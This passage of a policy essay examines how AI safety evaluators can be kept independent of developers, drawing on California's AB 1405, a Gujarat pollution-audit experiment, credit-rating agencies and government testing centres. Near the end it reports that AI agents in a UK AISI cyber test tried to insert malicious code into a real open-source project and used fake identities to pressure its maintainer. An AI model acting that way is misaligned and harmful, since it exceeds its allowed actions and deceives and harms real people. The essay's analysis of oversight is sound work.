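Business groups in California argued that accreditation was coming too early. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a registry without them would encourage questionable audits and create distrust. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* records that the Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, first sent a letter of concern saying that the field was still developing and that audits were costly. By August 2025 the Alliance opposed the bill, according to its *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

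These groups speak for companies that might have to pay for audits, but Bennett's point about standards is good and agrees with the analysis of the badge. A registry that lets in nearly everyone makes auditors look equal when they are not. That flaw would be a stronger reason to add inspection and a test of skill than to do nothing, since the accord's auditors will start work with no official check at all.

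Desai makes the opposite complaint, that the accord doesn't define qualifications, independence or conflicts of interest. Her example is a firm reviewing safety controls it helped to design. She wants accreditation and also independent quality review of assessments, which comes close to inspection. Her company would profit from that remedy, but anyone can confirm the omission by reading the accord.

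Without a definition of independence, developers write their own. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate. Its June 2026 framework for federal regulation would require evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer, and individual reviewers to have no major conflicts of interest. Evaluators would generally be free to publish their views on the developer's risk report and its conduct during the review, except for confidential information. These rules are sensible and in some respects stricter than California's, but for now the company being evaluated also decides whether its evaluator meets them.

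How strictly an accreditor defines "independent" could determine which evaluators qualify. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not meet the legal standard for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges concludes that METR would probably have to recuse itself from judging Anthropic.

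Critics have attacked evaluators for their beliefs as well as their friendships. Curi reports that some have singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a grave danger. One of the lead outside investigators of an OpenAI security incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR's spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. Curi also writes that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too closely tied to the top companies.

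Some of this criticism is fair. Any accreditor should ask about a connection such as marriage to a board member, and friendship can make an evaluator lenient even when no money is involved. But while ties to a developer's staff might make an evaluator too lenient, a belief that AI could be catastrophic would, if anything, make it too harsh. An accreditor that excluded people on both grounds would lose some of the evaluators that have published the most unwelcome findings.

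The legal wording gives an accreditor plenty of room to do this. California's agency must consider, as one ground for removal, conduct that "reasonably calls into question the integrity, objectivity, or competence" of an IVO. An official could use this ground against an evaluator that softened its reports, but an official under pressure from developers, or from politicians who dislike warnings about AI, could also use it against an evaluator whose staff had signed a petition. Large firms with no known opinions about AI and a strong interest in selling developers other services might pass most easily.

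AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants and their firms from some of its reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions, because the state's accountancy board already supervises them. Accountants have long experience with independence rules, but few can tell whether a model is hiding an ability. If the exemption made registration much cheaper for them than for technical evaluators, it could shift the market towards firms that are better at checking paperwork.

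Changes to AB 1405 show how hard it is to decide how strict auditor independence rules should be. Earlier versions barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. The final version forbids seeking or accepting a job with the client only during the audit, and otherwise relies on a general ban on interests that would impair objectivity. The earlier rules would have made it harder for a developer to reward a lenient auditor with a job, but they would also have kept former employees, who know best where a company's problems lie, from auditing it for a year after they left.

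An accreditor could reduce this conflict by applying its rules to individuals instead of whole organisations. It could require a colleague without a conflict to review the work of anyone who has one, as METR did in its autumn assessment of Anthropic. It could also judge evaluators partly by their record. If an evaluator's staff have friends at Anthropic but its findings hold up when an inspector repeats the work, that answers the main worry about those friendships. Without inspection, the accreditor could judge the evaluator only by its connections.

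## What government funding and assigned evaluators could change

Accreditation and inspection still let the developer choose its evaluator. Birch needs Alder to pick it again next year, and an accreditor can only make leniency riskier for Birch. Other remedies would reduce Alder's power to reward Birch. A public or pooled fund could pay the evaluator, a third party could assign evaluators to developers, or the state could do the testing itself. An independent body could also re-check a sample of assessments, a form of inspection that may work better alongside these remedies.

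Government funding and assigned evaluators have different effects, though proposals often combine them. Suppose a government fund paid Birch's fees but let Alder decide which evaluator got the work. Alder's business would be worth as much to Birch as before, so Birch would still profit from softening its findings whenever the chance of exposure was below 7.5%. If instead Alder paid the fee but a lottery chose the evaluator, nothing Birch wrote would change its chance of working for Alder again, so d would be zero in the inequality d × V > q × L. Birch would lose its ordinary reason to be lenient, though Alder could still tempt it with something other than the next assessment.

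### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed who chose, paid and checked factories' pollution auditors, and compared the results with the existing system (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

In Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential had been required since 1996 to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid an auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and send the readings to the state's pollution regulator. The system already had many of the safeguards that accreditation brings. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify auditors who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

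Regulators, auditors and plants nevertheless told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, roughly $480, for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, picked at random, moved to a new system for 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineering colleges, which never competed for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and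 the others got 40,000 or 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants in the old system, where auditors had no warning that anyone would check. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. About 73% of the auditors' readings lay between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. An auditor who invents a figure might well choose one in that range, since it passes without looking too good to be true. Across all pollutants, the share of readings reported as legal was 29 percentage points higher for the auditors than for the colleges.

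Under the new system, that gap shrank to about 5 points. Some false reporting continued, as 39% of the auditors' dust readings still lay just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. A typical firm was about 18 points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement.

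Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than that of plants in the old system, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. Capping the highest readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14, because extreme readings at a few plants in the old system account for part of it. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Honest reports changed what plants did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

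### Why the package is hard to take apart

Every plant in the new system got the assigned auditor, the central payment and the re-checks together. There were too few plants to test each change separately, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much each one contributed.

Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the reform depend on one another. If nobody re-checks the readings, an auditor can accept a higher fee and still take a bribe. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency wins business even with re-checks. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work, an auditor has a reason to skip the measurements, even when assigned by lottery.

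Some evidence hints at the effects of individual parts of the new system. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, although it had been falling. Auditors also became more accurate at plants in the old system after a recent re-check, perhaps because they realised that anyone could be re-checked. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else might explain these changes. Extra income alone probably didn't make auditors honest, because audit firms that earned it still misreported at the plants that had hired them.

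The study therefore offers little support for paying AI evaluators from a public fund while developers still choose them, and much more for a package that also assigns the evaluators and checks their work. The evidence covers only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might fade, for example if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### What could be copied with a handful of developers

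The central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Assessing six American developers twice a year would take twelve assessments. If each developer paid $5 million a year into a fund, the fund could spend $2.5 million on each assessment. That $5 million is 1% of the revenue at which Illinois will require an audit. A fixed fee would also stop evaluators from winning work by offering three days of testing at a third of the price.

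Random assignment would be harder because there are few evaluators and they have different skills. Only two or three might be able to test for biological dangers, and a developer could stay on good terms with all of them. Evaluators also need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is costly. A three-year term would preserve that knowledge and still prevent the developer from choosing its evaluator, although the evaluator might become too friendly with the developer's staff.

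A lottery wouldn't stop Alder from offering Birch other business. Suppose Alder had a $2 million consulting contract to give, and a soft report raised Birch's chance of getting it by 30 percentage points. Birch's expected gain would be $0.6 million. If Birch would lose its place in the lottery, worth $16 million, when exposed, softening the report would still be profitable if the chance of exposure was below 3.75%, half the original threshold. A ban on other business with developers would remove this gain too.

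Assigning evaluators by lottery would also make lenient ones easier to identify. At present, mild reports from Cedar might mean only that careful developers hire Cedar. Under a lottery, Cedar's reports should on average resemble other evaluators' reports unless Cedar is more lenient. With twelve assessments a year, though, it would take many years to tell leniency from luck.

Re-checking worked in Gujarat because the colleges could measure the same pollutant in the same place with the same technology. Someone re-checking an AI evaluation can repeat the attacks, but might disagree in good faith about whether the results make the safeguards weak. The accuracy bonus would work least well for AI evaluations, because paying evaluators to agree with a second evaluator would encourage them to guess what the second one would conclude and to avoid unusual tests that might reveal a danger nobody had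 thought of.

### A rater paid by investors

Another approach is to keep the existing evaluators and pay a rival that doesn't depend on the developers. Credit ratings offer a precedent in Egan-Jones, a small American agency that earns its fees from investors, so it doesn't lose a client by giving a company a low rating.

Xia (2014) compared S&P's ratings of companies before and after Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, began to cover them. S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk, and its rating changes carried more information. But Egan-Jones may have started covering companies when investors were becoming worried about them, and S&P might have paid closer attention to those companies anyway. Becker and Milbourn's findings suggest that competition from Fitch had the opposite effect. Fitch was paid by the same issuers as S&P, so a new competitor's effect may depend on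 who pays it.

*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* finds that managers also volunteered more bad news after Egan-Jones began to cover their company, especially where issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate ratings. Coverage by S&P had no such effect. Managers presumably saw less point in hiding a problem that an independent rater was likely to find.

Investor-paid ratings are not necessarily better. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared Egan-Jones with three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither way of paying produced stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and at best equally accurate. This is compatible with Xia's result, since S&P may have improved partly in response to Egan-Jones.

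CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research suggesting that investors' preferences are also likely to bias the ratings they pay for, although scrutiny from the rated company's investors could counteract the bias. An investor who already owns a bond may not want it downgraded. A government that wants its country to lead in AI could have a similar conflict of interest if it funded evaluators.

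Investor-paid raters also struggle to earn enough, because investors can benefit from ratings that others have bought. In Bongaerts's model (*The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, 2019), this free-riding helps to stop investor-paid ratings from dominating the market, and duplicated work is a waste. For frontier AI, some duplication would be worth paying for, because a second evaluation is one of the few ways to discover that the first was lenient.

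A publicly funded evaluator could serve the same role as Egan-Jones, but with less information. A credit rater can learn a lot from a company's published accounts, but an evaluator without the developer's consent can test a model only after its release, as METR did with DeepSeek and Qwen, when it is too late to influence the release decision.

### The American plan to assign credit raters

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress nearly stopped issuers from choosing who rated their structured finance products, the bundles of loans whose ratings had failed so badly. In May 2010, the Senate passed Senator Al Franken's proposal for a system to assign rating agencies to these products. As Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains, the final law only ordered the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study whether a public utility or a self-regulatory body could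 assign the agencies.

The law still favored assignment, since the U.S. Code (2010) said the SEC "shall implement" the Senate's system unless it determined that an alternative would better serve the public interest and protect investors. According to the law firm Orrick, the SEC's December 2012 report to Congress compared assignment with two other options, changing an existing programme for raters of these products and paying raters differently. The report recommended a roundtable as the next step. The trade publication Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that SEC staff wanted more research before deciding how to proceed.

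The SEC never introduced the system for assigning raters, so this episode shows how easily assignment can stall, but not whether it works. The law did not require a vote to reject the plan, and issuers could keep choosing their raters while the SEC considered it. By March 2024, S&P, Moody's and Fitch still took 91% of the industry's revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

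The doubts about assignment had some basis. An agency that gets its share of the work whatever it does has less reason to employ good analysts, and investors who rely on its ratings will suffer even if it favors nobody. An assigning body therefore has to judge quality, which gives it power over the raters. Gujarat dealt with this by re-checking readings and paying for accuracy. Accuracy is harder to check for bond ratings, because bonds may take years to default, and harder still for evaluations of AI models.

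### Plans for AI evaluators

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed federal rules that combine several of these remedies. Each developer would have to regularly engage at least one independent evaluator. Governments would provide funding or arrange a pooled fund, so that evaluators need not depend on any particular developer, and would help new organisations enter the field.

The framework also describes "evaluator shopping", in which developers seek the evaluators who will ask the least of them and judge them most generously. To counter it, agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their public reasoning, then randomly assign the highly rated ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. It is unusual for a company to suggest giving up its choice of evaluator. But Anthropic says only that agencies "could" do this, while it recommends the duty to hire an evaluator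 outright. If legislators adopted only the duty and the fund, Alder would still choose its own evaluator.

Rating evaluators before the lottery would give them a reason to do good work, which a simple lottery would not. But an evaluator's public reasoning is only a partial guide to the quality of its work. Birch could write a careful, well-argued report and still leave out the Welsh attacks that got past Alder's safeguards. The ratings would be more useful if they also used re-checks of finished assessments.

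Anthropic's framework is stronger on access. An agency could find a violation if an evaluator had too little time or access for a proper assessment, and could then bar the developer from releasing further covered models until it fixed the problem. That would make it much riskier for Alder to punish a harsh report by giving Birch four days instead of four weeks. Someone would still have to decide how much time is enough, and Birch would have to be willing to complain.

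The Federation of American Scientists wants its proposed clearinghouse to accredit and assign auditors, and to collect fees from developers that opt in. The fees would reduce the money needed from Congress, but a developer with something to hide could stay out. The proposal also responds to Supreme Court decisions that the Federation says have weakened the independence of federal agencies. An official clearinghouse would be vulnerable to the same problem, and one that chose every evaluator would be an obvious target for political pressure.

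A private body might be better protected. Tech Policy Press recommends that an independent non-profit administer a common fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This would also ease antitrust worries about competitors pooling their money. The fund would set minimum qualifications and approve evaluation methods. But independent administration would do little to discourage leniency if developers could choose any qualified evaluator and stop contributing when they disliked the results.

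### When the state does the testing

A salaried government tester has no clients to lose, and so has no reason to be lenient to keep them. Car inspections show how strong that incentive can be for private testers. Hubbard (1998), in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, found that California drivers could generally give garages reasons to help their cars pass. The working-paper version, *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, reports that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed them than to one that had failed them. In the long run, an independent garage that failed one more car a month lost an average of 5.6 inspections a month. Garages might have been expected to fail more cars to sell repairs, so their wish to keep customers was evidently strong.

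Governments have other interests, however. In May 2026, NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards institute, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that its testing centre would evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. The centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards. According to MeriTalk, the centre had renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

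The government has since renamed the centre. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the job of testing models for dangers to national security and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. An alarming finding about an American model would be a strong argument for such regulation, so the centre has a reason to prefer a milder one, though its staff may well report the alarming finding anyway.

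The centre also depends on developers' consent, since its agreements with them are voluntary. It could assess GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, because its developer, Z.ai, had made it available to download, but it needs the company's cooperation to test an unreleased American model. A developer unhappy with the centre could provide the model later or with its safeguards intact, much as Alder could with Birch.

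Britain has shown that a government tester can publish embarrassing results. Over four days in July 2026, UK AISI tested AI agents on cybersecurity challenges with the agents' safety filters switched off. According to Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, the agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* gives the institute's count of 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute knew of no harm to anyone.

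The announcement is weak evidence about leniency, because the agents had targeted real people and the institute could hardly have kept quiet. The institute was also admitting its own mistake. The count for each model is better evidence, because the institute singled out a company whose cooperation it needs. But Anthropic said it planned to assess the transcripts too, so this did not test what happens when a developer objects.

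Private evaluators make similar mistakes. Anthropic reported four other incidents in evaluations built by one outside partner. In each, Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. Moving the tests into government would not make them safer to run.

### Pressure, secrecy and small budgets

The American centre shows that a government tester can be weakened without anyone rewriting its reports. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November, reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A new director had lasted only days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings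 to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

The story gives no example of a softened finding. But when a tester stops publishing, outsiders can no longer check for one, or tell whether the tester found nothing or something awkward. Political pressure could also make findings too harsh, for instance against a developer that had quarrelled with the government.

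Some secrecy is necessary because some dangers shouldn't be described in public, and the agreements of May 2026 let staff examine these in classified settings. But the government has also been secretive about its rules. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of the new federal process remained confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that by September the White House had still not released the voluntary testing framework it had finalised the month before. A government can publish how it tests and how many models it has tested without revealing how to build a weapon. If it doesn't, readers can't judge whether a reassuring result came from a thorough test.

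The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. METR raised commitments of about seven times the centre's annual funding in six months. A government tester must also hire from the same small pool of experts as developers and private evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre that could recruit more competitively than an ordinary government office. That would help with salaries, but Congress could still cut the budget after an unwelcome finding, just as a developer might end an evaluator's contract.

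A levy on developers, paid into a fund that neither they nor a single minister could redirect, would be a steadier source of funding. It could also pay for several evaluators, so a political appointee who silenced one would not silence them all. The state could keep the classified tests, because it has relevant information that private evaluators lack, and re-check some of the private work. This division would cost more than a single public tester, but it would make it harder for developers and the government to influence every evaluator at once.

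The table considers each remedy as if a government adopted it alone. Most entries are inferred from the cases above, because the only experiment tested several remedies together.

| Premise of the leniency argument | A public or pooled fund pays | A third party assigns the evaluator | Someone re-checks a sample | The state does the testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can choose among evaluators | Still true | No longer true, unless developers can veto or opt out | Still true | No longer true for that test, but developers may be able to refuse it |
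| 2. Evaluators gain from being chosen | Still true if the money follows the developer's choice; weaker if the fund pays regardless, though access still matters | Assessment fees no longer depend on pleasing the developer; access, jobs and other contracts still might | Still true | Staff earn no fees from developers but need access and government support |
| 3. Developers prefer milder findings | Still true | Still true | Still true | Still true, and the government may share the preference |
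| 4. Mildness is hard to detect | Little change | Slightly easier to detect, after many assessments | Easier to detect if the re-checker gets the same access and test methods are clear enough | Harder to detect if results are secret |
| 5. The penalty is smaller than the gain | Gain falls if payment doesn't depend on the developer; penalty rises if the fund drops lenient evaluators | Gain falls sharply | Penalty becomes more likely, but still depends on someone imposing it | No fees at stake, but the penalty depends on the same government |
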